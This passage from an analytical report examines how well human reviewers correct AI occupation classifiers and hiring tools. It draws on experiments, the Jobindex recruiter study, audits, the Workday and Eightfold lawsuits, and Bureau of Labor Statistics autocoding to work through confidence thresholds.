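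Every participant saw the same 14 recommendations, but the highlighting differed by group. One group saw no highlighting, a second saw highlighted words related to the work, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as "husband". To keep the recommendations the same, the researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies and used biographies on which the models agreed. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the highlighting.

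The highlighting didn't make participants more accurate. They got 59.5% right without it, 56.9% with work-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. But it did change which people they misclassified. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode 4.5 percentage points more of the recommendations than those who saw work-related words. They seem to have suspected bias, and they recoded more women as professors, including women who were teachers.

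As a result, one gender gap halved. Without highlighting, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than male professors. When the gendered words were highlighted, the difference was 9.7 points. Participants had shifted some errors from women to men but had not caught more errors overall. Highlighting the work-related words widened the gaps, even though participants rated that version of the AI as fairer. A platform that judged its review process by reviewers' confidence in the system would have picked the version with the larger gaps.

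*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Some studies find that people make better decisions when they see explanations, but it is often unclear whether the explanations helped them think or just persuaded them to trust the AI.

One small experiment with biographies had a better result. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 26 people, most of them with experience of machine learning. Half predicted people's incomes. The other half read biographies and chose each person's occupation from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. The biography group first judged 16 biographies alone, then the same 16 with the AI's help.

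For eight of the biographies, the AI's prediction came with highlighted words. For the other eight, it came with the two most similar biographies from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants got 60.0% right alone, 64.4% with the highlighted words and 71.2% with the similar biographies. The AI got 62.5% right, so participants did better with the similar biographies than either they or the AI did alone.

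The researchers had included extra AI errors on purpose, so that they could see how people responded to them. On ordinary biographies the AI was right 75.4% of the time, which would make reviewing it harder. The published counts are detailed enough to work out $c$ and $d$ and apply them to the higher accuracy:

| | Highlighted words | Similar biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed ($c$) | 23% | 49% |
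| Correct answers spoiled ($d$) | 11% | 15% |
| Accuracy in the experiment (AI alone: 62.5%) | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Expected accuracy on ordinary biographies (AI alone: 75.4%) | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The last row assumes that $c$ and $d$ would stay the same. If so, review with similar biographies would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and review with highlighted words would lower it by more than 2 points. With a classifier that is right 81% of the time, like the best one on the Jobs12K test, both kinds of review would lower accuracy.

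The biography group had only 13 people, and Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. Some of the improvement may also have come from reading each biography a second time. Still, similar biographies doubled the share of errors that people fixed, and no kind of highlighting came close to that. Participants complained about the highlighting in particular. One said it made them "think less", and another admitted scanning the colored words and skipping the rest.

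### Reviewing hiring recommendations

Experiments on hiring recommendations test how people decide whom to interview, not how they decide what someone's occupation is. They are relevant because the reviewers are in a similar position, with a machine's answer on the screen and little time.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how people respond to racially biased recommendations. The 528 participants read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were men with similar qualifications. The fifth had a résumé written for a different occupation. The experiment covered 16 occupations, eight well-paid and high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and eight low-paid and low-status (such as usher).

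The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias. For the moderate level, they copied the preferences of three real language models that had ranked the same kinds of résumés. Participants had to choose an odd number of people, so anyone who avoided the fifth candidate ended up with either mostly White picks or mostly non-White ones. The table shows how often the picks were mostly White:

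| Recommendations favoring White candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Half | 49% | 54% |
| About three quarters | 75% | 70% |
| About one quarter | 25% | 23% |
| All | 90% | 85% |
| None | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or balanced advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the bias almost exactly. They resisted the advice only when it always favored one side, and even then only slightly.

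These effects are very large, but participants could easily justify following the advice because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. A participant who used the advice as a tie-breaker didn't choose a worse candidate. The effect could be smaller for occupation codes, because one code usually fits better than another and a reviewer who knows the occupations has a reason to disagree. The effects in the experiment don't depend on the age of the models, because the researchers controlled the recommendations.

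The fifth candidate is more directly relevant to misclassification. He had the wrong background for the job and the AI never recommended him, yet participants picked him in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. Wilson and colleagues treated this as a sign of inattention and excluded those trials, which makes sense for a study of bias. But a platform can't exclude its inattentive reviewers afterward, and these participants missed a much more obvious mismatch than that between a surgeon and a physician.

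The researchers also looked for a way to make people less susceptible. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test used reaction times to measure how readily participants associated racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices, with shifts of about 13%. For example, they chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

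This is the only intervention in the study that seemed to help, and the evidence for it is thin. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. For Asian candidates, the shift meant fewer selections for low-status jobs, which is less stereotyped but doesn't help Asian people applying for those jobs. People's test scores didn't predict their choices, so the intervention may have worked just by reminding them of stereotypes.

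Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions. When the recommendations for high-status jobs always favored non-White candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to pick mostly White candidates than when they had no advice.

### Better advice, less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, rather than crowd workers, to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. This experiment also tested hiring software, not occupation classification. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and their judgments could be checked against results from an international test of adult skills.

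In Dell'Acqua's theory, better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a recruiter who reads carefully has a chance to correct its recommendation on one résumé in four. If it is right 95% of the time, the same amount of reading gives the recruiter that chance on only one in twenty. Once the AI is accurate enough, it makes sense for the recruiter to stop reading and accept the recommendation, and the recruiter then no longer adds anything.

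The results fit the theory, according to an account in Big Think. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI, who stayed more alert and improved over time. If people reviewing occupation codes behave the same way, $c$ falls as the classifier improves.

Peng and colleagues also found that people made less accurate decisions with the more accurate model, but their participants followed that model too little, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed theirs too much. Telling reviewers to trust the software less would have helped Dell'Acqua's recruiters but harmed Peng's participants.

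A comparison between two groups of recruiters shows that better AI can make people careless, but this doesn't mean a platform should buy a worse classifier. The platform also needs to know how each AI would have done without the recruiters. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, questions the usual reading of the experiment and reasonably asks whether it might be better if the human were asleep. If the better AI alone beats both groups, careless reviewers waste money but may do less harm than diligent ones who keep changing correct answers.

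### When review was useful

Lack of expertise is the simplest explanation for the poor results on biographies. A person who is right 52% of the time about physicians can do little to improve a classifier that is right 85% of the time, unless they can tell which 15% of its answers to change. General hiring experience doesn't seem to be enough. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed how people responded to biased advice, although few participants had much. Professional experience didn't seem to be enough for Dell'Acqua's recruiters either.

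Knowledge of the particular task may matter more. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people who did better without AI also did better with it. They also cite a study in which junior child welfare caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely than senior ones did. The case for expert review is plausible, but the experiments described here did not test it because none of them used trained occupation coders.

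The evidence on time is also indirect. The participants who did best, those who saw similar biographies, had no strict time limit and had to explain their thinking aloud, while the crowd workers and résumé screeners had about a minute per person. But these groups differed in many other ways. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that provides better evidence. Researchers designed the task to slow people down, and participants relied on the AI more appropriately but disliked the extra effort.

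Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the classifier's is easy to add as a safeguard, but it works only partly. In the biography task, participants' first answers were often right when the AI was wrong. Participants shown highlighted words kept their right answer in only 7 of 17 such cases and changed it after seeing the AI's in the other 10. Those shown similar biographies kept it in 15 of 20. Early answers are still useful because they show the platform where the reviewer and the classifier disagreed before either influenced the outcome.

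Human review is most promising when reviewers know where the classifier tends to fail. In 10 cases in Chen and colleagues' biography task, the AI had been wrong about both similar biographies. It was also wrong about the new one in all 10, and participants corrected it in 9. When it had been right about both similar biographies but was wrong about the new one, they corrected it in only 6 of 16 cases. These numbers are tiny, but a platform could reproduce the signal if it has enough reliably coded records to find similar ones.

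People also seem to resist bias they recognize. Among Wilson and colleagues' participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them, extreme bias that favored White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones changed choices by only 4% on average. Equally extreme bias in the opposite, unfamiliar direction changed them by 49%. A reviewer may well notice that a classifier codes women as nurses but miss errors that follow no stereotype.

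Platforms can tell reviewers about less obvious patterns of bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this with loan applications in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They built one model that was biased against women and another that was biased against people who had attended women's colleges. Explanations of the predictions made participants more likely to go along with the bias. The second model's bias was harder to spot, but after learning both that the model was biased and which colleges were associated with women, participants gave the disadvantaged applicants more favorable predictions.

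That made the decisions fairer between groups, but not necessarily more accurate. Participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study also corrected for a bias they suspected, and their decisions were no more accurate. If a platform warned its reviewers that the classifier often codes female surgeons as physicians, they would probably recode more women as surgeons, including some who really are physicians.

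## What has been observed on working hiring platforms

Kaya and Bogers studied what recruiters do on a real platform, Jobindex, which experiments with crowd workers and invented recommendations can't show. The recruiters handled 58,765 vacancies over 27 months with a recommender they were free to use or ignore. They chose a more even mix of women and men than the recommender did. Those who looked at its suggestions before searching by hand chose the most even mix.

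The study is about gender balance in hiring software. It doesn't test whether the candidates' occupation codes were correct, and Jobindex doesn't know which candidates got the job.

### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

When a Jobindex recruiter opens a vacancy, the software shows 100 recommended CVs. The recruiter can go through them or skip straight to a manual search of the database. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 vacancies and skipped them for 21,695. On average, recruiters see about 106 CVs per vacancy and contact 23 people. The search results hide names, photos and dates of birth.

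Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})}{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})}$$

Both probabilities are shares of all the CVs online that month. If recruiters contacted 10% of the men in the database and 8% of the women, $R$ would be 0.8. Where candidates hadn't stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names. The trends were the same when they used only stated genders.

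For the recommender alone, they imagined that Jobindex had automatically contacted its top-ranked candidates, as many per vacancy as the recruiter really contacted. That gave a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations reached 0.81, and recruiters who looked at them reached 0.85. (The paper's text gives the gap between the last two as 0.063, but its own table makes it 0.041.)

The ratio also changed as recruiters narrowed down their candidates:

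| | CVs seen | CVs opened | People contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them, overall | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| – candidates picked from the recommendations | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| – candidates found in later manual searches | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

In every row, the gender mix was more even among the people contacted than among the CVs seen. Among the recommended CVs they saw, recruiters contacted women about 22% more often than men (the ratio for people contacted divided by the ratio for CVs seen, 0.79/0.65). Kaya and Bogers credit the extra attention that recruiters pay before they contact someone, and suggest that recruiters may also be aiming for variety, perhaps without realizing it. But the recommender may have included more men who didn't suit the job. The data can't separate these explanations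 without a measure of who was qualified.

Candidates picked from the recommendations were a slightly less even mix (0.79) than those chosen by recruiters who never looked at the recommendations (0.81). The gain came from the manual searches afterwards, which produced a more even mix (0.88). Roughly three quarters of the people contacted must have come from these searches for the two groups to average 0.85.

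Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations improved the later searches, though they can't say how. A simpler explanation may be that the list had already supplied the men who were easiest to find. The manual search would then mostly turn up people the list had missed, and more of those would be women.

### Did the recommendations help?

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The two groups of vacancies may therefore have differed from the start, and the recommender's results suggest that they did. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.71 on vacancies where recruiters looked at them and 0.70 on all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives 0.66 where recruiters looked at the recommendations and 0.61 where they skipped them.

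No recruiter had influenced these lists, and nobody retrained the recommender during the study, so the difference of 0.03 to 0.05 presumably comes from the vacancies. Recruiters who used the recommendations beat those who didn't by 0.04, and the choice of vacancies could explain most or all of that advantage.

Recruiters improved on the recommender's top picks by about 0.13 on vacancies where they skipped its list, and by 0.14 where they looked at it. So the study is decent evidence that recruiters made the selection more even, but weak evidence that the recommendations helped them do it.

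The balance in the combined workflow also improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the recommender's strengths and weaknesses. However, the recommender's top picks became more balanced too, without any retraining, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in who was posting CVs.

The identity of the recruiter hardly mattered, as differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation. More even lists also didn't put candidates off. About 15% of the people contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest didn't reply, and the share of positive replies was almost unrelated to gender balance. A positive reply shows that the candidate was interested, not that they were right for the job. (Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data.)

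### Job categories and the missing baseline

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that anyone treated women unfairly, because the baseline is every CV online, including those of people who couldn't do the job. Suppose a database has 500 women and 500 men, and 20 of the women and 80 of the men are electricians. If a recruiter contacts one in ten of the female electricians and one in ten of the male electricians for a job, two women and eight men are contacted. The overall ratio is 0.25, even though every electrician had the same chance.

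To get closer to a fair comparison, Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratio within Jobindex's 87 job categories, so that it compared female electricians with male ones. Women had the higher rate of contact in only 13 categories. These are some of the most lopsided ones:

| Job category | Larger group | Ratio within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63% women | 3.19 |
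| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Executive management | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Telecommunications | 76% men | 0.37 |

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may overcompensate, for example by contacting more men in childcare because they know that few men work there. This explanation fits only 6 of the 20 categories they list. In the other 14, recruiters contacted the larger group at a higher rate, though the difference was very small in one of them. The biographies study found a similar pattern, in which classifiers more often missed people in occupations with few of their own gender.

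Occupation classification may be part of the cause. Software assigns each CV to at least one of the 87 categories. It learned from job postings that Jobindex's copywriters labelled by hand and from records of which jobs people had interacted with. The paper gives no accuracy figure for this classifier, and its errors could create a gap within a category even if recruiters were fair. For example, the electrician category might contain 100 men and 25 women, where all the men are electricians but the software has miscoded 10 of the women. If recruiters contact 20% of the real electricians and no one else, they contact 20 men and 3 women. The rates are then 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.6, which is almost exactly the one observed.

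There is no evidence that this happened, but an audit that took the categories as correct would miss it.

### When discretion made hiring worse

A more even list isn't necessarily a better one. In field studies that followed candidates further into the hiring process, the results were less favorable to human judgment, though these studies examined hiring decisions, not occupation codes.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test produced a recommendation that managers could overrule. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who seemed to overrule it more often made hires who left sooner. Their exceptions did more harm than good, even though a manager who meets an applicant may learn something that a test can't measure. Reviewers of occupation codes likewise do harm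 when they introduce more errors than they fix.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a field experiment in white-collar hiring. Candidates chosen with machine learning were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer. The improvement came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as people with little experience or no referral, whom human screeners had judged inconsistently. This is encouraging for people with unusual careers, but an algorithm trained on human decisions can also copy the bias in them.

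In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI tool that scores job interviews. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants, chosen at random, to a recorded interview on a platform with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and the AI tool independently scored 1,019 interviews, and the researchers later looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn.

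The AI's scores predicted whether people had found work a year later, and how senior they were, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced their scores for all the other answers.

This result is impressive, but "success" here depended on other employers, and most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If some of the applicants later applied to those companies, a high score could have helped them get hired and so contributed to the success it predicted. This probably can't explain the whole difference, but only a measure of job performance could rule that out.

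The tool also scored only the people who completed an interview. Compared with having no interview, recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or about half, and live online interviews cut it by 17 points. Some of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer could therefore have fewer good applicants even if it assessed them more accurately.

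Avery and colleagues found that AI favored women more than recruiters did, while Kaya and Bogers found the opposite. The two studies used different software for different tasks. Kaya and Bogers think their recommender may have learned biases from when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. The contrast is a good reason to test each product, since general claims about bias in AI or people don't predict which will do better.

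Avery and colleagues also compared recruiters with software rather than studying recruiters who corrected it. Of these studies, *Discretion in Hiring* comes closest to testing such correction, but its recommendations came from a job test. Choosing whom to hire is also harder than identifying someone's occupation, so a trained reviewer might still do well with occupation codes.

### What surveys and inspections have found

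Employers believe their own software rejects good candidates. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and more than 8,000 people who were out of work or underemployed. Of the employers, 88% agreed that their process screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed that this happened to candidates with mid-level skills.

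The survey predates modern language models, and these percentages are shares of employers who hold an opinion, not shares of candidates. Executives can't easily count good applicants whom nobody reviewed. Still, an occupation filter can exclude people in the same way.

The UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender or ethnicity, often from a name. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. The audits covered privacy and fairness and didn't produce an error rate for occupation codes.

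For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested free trial versions of two products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It advertised ten identical vacancies for a technologist and ten for a legal officer, then sent the same invented candidate's CV to each vacancy of the same type.

On Talenteria, the scores for the same legal officer CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a second round, the group set a rejection threshold of 6, and two of the ten identical candidates scored below it. With only ten candidates, the underlying chance of falling below 6 could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The software didn't apply the threshold reliably either. It put two technologists with a score of 2.83 in the "Reject" folder but not others with the same score.

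With this kind of error, the score changes at random with each application, so a candidate who is unlucky today may be lucky tomorrow, but a wrong occupation code is stored and hides the same candidate every time. A platform that always made the same mistake would get a perfect result on a test like this one.

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write CVs based on the job descriptions. These scored higher than the human-written ones on both products, even though one had a placeholder instead of a degree. The group suggests that the software may give higher scores for matching keywords. If so, candidates who describe real experience in unusual words are at a disadvantage, just as candidates with unusual job titles are.

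The case closest to misclassification involved a screening question about programming languages. The expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The invented candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, along with AI tools. Talenteria gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match". A recruiter with technical knowledge would probably have accepted it, since "JS" means JavaScript and languages can be learned. Talenteria replied that these questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country.

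Some of the group's criticisms are weaker than others. When the group added a requirement for proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish, one Manatal score rose from 60% to 70%. The group objected because the CV didn't name any languages, but a CV written in English is evidence that the candidate knows English. The group also didn't ask recruiters to score the same CV ten times. Avery and colleagues' recruiters were inconsistent too, so the software's consistency should be compared with that of real recruiters.

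At the time of the test, a recruiter on Talenteria could move a candidate to another folder but couldn't change the score. A colleague who took over the vacancy would see an accepted candidate with a low score and might reverse the decision. Talenteria says it now lets recruiters override the match score and has moved to a newer language model. Manatal didn't reply.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its hiring software and was rejected every time. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting by the Columbus radio station BIN 1230. The plaintiffs accuse Workday of discriminating by race, sex,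 age and disability, but no court has decided whether it did.

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. The order quotes Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, one of the tools in dispute. The tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". So the dispute is about matching skills, and that description doesn't include an occupation code.

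Workday argues that employers make the decisions. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". Judge Rita Lin found that this didn't settle the matter, because the claim is that Workday's software takes part in the decision, and it can do that without rejecting anyone automatically.

Most of the case has survived so far. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a June 2026 ruling let most of the new claims proceed, including a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability or illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday make an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs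 asked in September to bring their claims as a class action.

Workday responded with two filings on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on a small news site. In one, Workday opposes the class action, which it says would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers that each set up the software differently. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

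Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This could mean that the software wasn't the cause, but most applications fail anyway, so a list of failures would look much the same whether or not the software made them more likely.

It is hard to draw conclusions from a run of rejections. The plaintiffs' side, citing a Workday witness, says employers received 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. Among people with a quarter of that chance, about 15% would. Such a run could result from age discrimination, from applying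 for unsuitable jobs or, in principle, from a miscoded résumé. The applicant can't tell which without seeing what the software recorded.

### The suit against Eightfold

Another lawsuit concerns access to those records. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, a company whose software assesses job applicants for large employers, in a California state court in January 2026. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which their lawyers filed, relies on a federal law about consumer reports and on California law. The central allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), is that Eightfold compiles hidden reports on applicants and gives them no chance to correct mistakes.

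According to the law firm Akin Gump's (2026) summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold predicts how well people fit a job and labels them "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer reviews their application. The plaintiffs also allege that it collects social media profiles and location data. Eightfold told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't scrape social media and uses only data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

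The case has since moved to federal court. Eightfold AI's main argument is that it sells software for employers' internal use and so isn't a consumer reporting agency under the federal law (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

The reported allegations don't include a wrong occupation code. But if the plaintiffs win, candidates like Hanna might benefit more than they would from a ruling in the Workday case. A data scientist who could see "data entry keyer" in her profile would spot the mistake at once, without having to prove that it had kept her from getting a job.

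### No documented case of harm from a wrong occupation code

None of these studies, investigations or lawsuits documents a person who lost work because of a wrong occupation code. The closest case is an invented programmer who failed Talenteria's screening question.

The lack of documented cases isn't strong evidence that wrong codes rarely harm candidates, because hardly anyone has been able to see such harm. Kaya and Bogers had the records of every search but didn't check the job categories. The people suing Workday know that employers rejected them, but not what the software did. To document a case, someone would need the candidate's stored code, the candidate's real occupation and the searches that left the candidate out.

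The Jobindex figures allow a rough estimate of what a candidate could lose on one platform. Recruiters there contacted people about 1.35 million times in 27 months and had a database of about 180,000 CVs, or roughly three contacts a year for each CV. A candidate whom recruiters could never find would miss all of these contacts. About 15% of contacts get a positive reply, so the candidate would miss about one welcome approach every two years. People in sought-after occupations would lose more. At Jobindex, the loss from a wrong code would usually be smaller, because the recommender reads the whole CV and recruiters can also search by keyword.

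A platform could measure the harm directly by having experts find several hundred miscoded CVs, correcting a random half right away and the rest six months later, and counting how often recruiters contacted each group in between. At the Jobindex rate, a CV gets between one and two contacts in six months. If a wrong code halved that, a few hundred CVs would be enough to detect the difference.

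## Ways to divide the work between classifier, expert and candidate

The crowd workers and recruiters who reviewed recommendations in these studies had no training in occupation codes. Statistical offices and health researchers employ trained coders, and some now share the work with software. Their records show how trained coders compare with a classifier and which jobs are worth a coder's time. But the coders work on injury reports and survey answers, not résumés, so most of what follows applies findings from other fields to hiring.

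### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

In 2014, clerks at the US Census Bureau were still reviewing over 2 million industry and occupation codes a year, according to *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding* (Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely, 2014). That year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to automate a similar task. It collects about 300,000 reports of workplace injuries and illnesses a year. Each has a job title and a few lines about what happened, and needs an SOC code as well as codes for the injury.

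A Bureau economist, Alexander Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, compared the staff's codes with those of two classifiers on 1,000 reports. To establish the right answers, three experts from different regions coded each report from scratch without seeing the original codes, and the national office settled their disagreements. The table shows how often the occupation code was right:

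| | Full SOC code | First two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 68.3% | 83.4% |
| Classifier in use at the time | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| New neural network | 78.6% | 90.2% |

Almost a third of the staff's codes were still wrong after automated checks and then human review at the state and national offices. The review may have helped, but Measure doesn't report how accurate the codes were before it.

Both classifiers learned from about 1.3 million reports that Bureau staff had coded or reviewed. They could still outperform the staff, presumably because individual coders make different mistakes and a classifier learns the most common answer. The test also favored the classifiers because it used reports from the same survey. Even the regional experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average. Some job titles have no single right answer; a "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two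 SOC codes, but the rules allow only one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept its coders but gave them fewer codes to assign. Its classifier assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019, according to *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). The share fell to 65% in 2020 and was back at 89% by 2023. The table doesn't explain the drop. The pandemic may have brought in unfamiliar cases, and Measure had warned in 2017 that new versions of the coding lists might force a temporary return to manual coding. A platform that adopts a new occupation list should also expect to code more jobs manually for a while.

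In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure says that automation gave staff more time to contact companies and review the results. Calling the employer can supply information that rereading the report can't. A hiring platform can ask the candidate, who is an even better source.

### How a confidence threshold works

Setting and using a confidence threshold takes four steps:

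1. The classifier gives each possible code a score and proposes the code with the highest one, $s$.
2. Experts code a sample of the same records without seeing the proposals. The platform groups the sample by score and counts how often the proposals match the experts' codes. If only 75% of the codes with a score of 0.9 match, the platform treats 0.9 as 0.75.
3. The platform chooses a threshold, $t$.
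4. It accepts every code with a score of at least $t$ and sends the rest to a reviewer.

The second step is calibration. A score is calibrated if it equals the share of codes that are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{code correct} \mid s = p) = p.$$

Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes the Bureau's scores as roughly calibrated. To find the best threshold, the Bureau tried values from 0 to 100%. For each value, it used the classifier's code when the score was above the threshold and the human's code when it was below, then compared the combined results with the experts' codes.

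A platform that knows how good its reviewers are can also calculate the threshold. As before, $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers fix and $d$ is the share of correct codes that they spoil. If a code has a probability $p$ of being right, review changes that probability by $(1-p)c - pd$. This is positive only when $p$ is below

$$t^* = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

A reviewer who fixes half the errors and spoils 5% of the correct codes should therefore see only codes with a score below 0.91. The limit is lower for less skilled reviewers, so they should see fewer codes. For the crowd workers who reviewed a neural network's picks of surgeons, with $c = 0.355$ and $d = 0.28$, it is 0.56.

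### An example with 10,000 résumés

Suppose a platform codes the current job on 10,000 résumés, and the scores are calibrated:

| Score | Résumés | Share correct | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 4,000 | 97% | 120 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 1,500 | 78% | 330 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 1,300 | 60% | 520 |
| Below 0.50 | 1,200 | 40% | 720 |

The classifier is right 81% of the time overall, like the best one on the Jobs12K test. The reviewer again fixes half the errors and spoils 5% of the correct codes, and takes a minute per résumé. Raising the threshold has these effects:

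| Codes accepted without review | Reviewer hours | Wrong codes nobody reviewed | Wrong codes left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1,890 | 1,890 |
| Score of 0.50 or more | 20 | 1,170 | 1,554 |
| Score of 0.70 or more | 42 | 650 | 1,333 |
| Score of 0.85 or more | 67 | 320 | 1,227 |
| Score of 0.95 or more | 100 | 120 | 1,217 |
| None | 167 | 0 | 1,351 |

The first 20 hours of review remove 336 wrong codes. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 33 hours and removes only 10 more. Reviewing every code takes four times as long as using a threshold of 0.70 and leaves slightly more wrong codes, because the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct among the highest-scoring codes.

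The reviewer saw most of the remaining errors but missed them. Better reviewers would fix more of those, but at a threshold of 0.95, even a perfect reviewer would leave the 120 errors with high scores.

Calibration doesn't prevent these confident errors. Among codes with a calibrated score of 0.97, about 3 in 100 are wrong, and the people affected are likely to be unusual. Suppose 97 out of 100 "data specialists" at insurance companies enter data for a living. Then 0.97 is the right score for data entry keyer. If Hanna, our data scientist, is one of the other three, the platform accepts the wrong code and no reviewer sees her résumé.

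Scores can also be calibrated for the whole database but too high for one group, such as veterans, so a platform should check calibration separately for each group it can identify. If it bought its classifier, it should also redo the calibration on its own résumés, because accuracy usually drops on unfamiliar data.

A second classifier can help find errors that the first makes with high confidence. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* describes a system for injury codes that uses two models' agreement and scores to decide which cases need a person. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. Two classifiers given only "data specialist" and an insurer's name would probably both assign Hanna the wrong code.

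### What OPERAS saved

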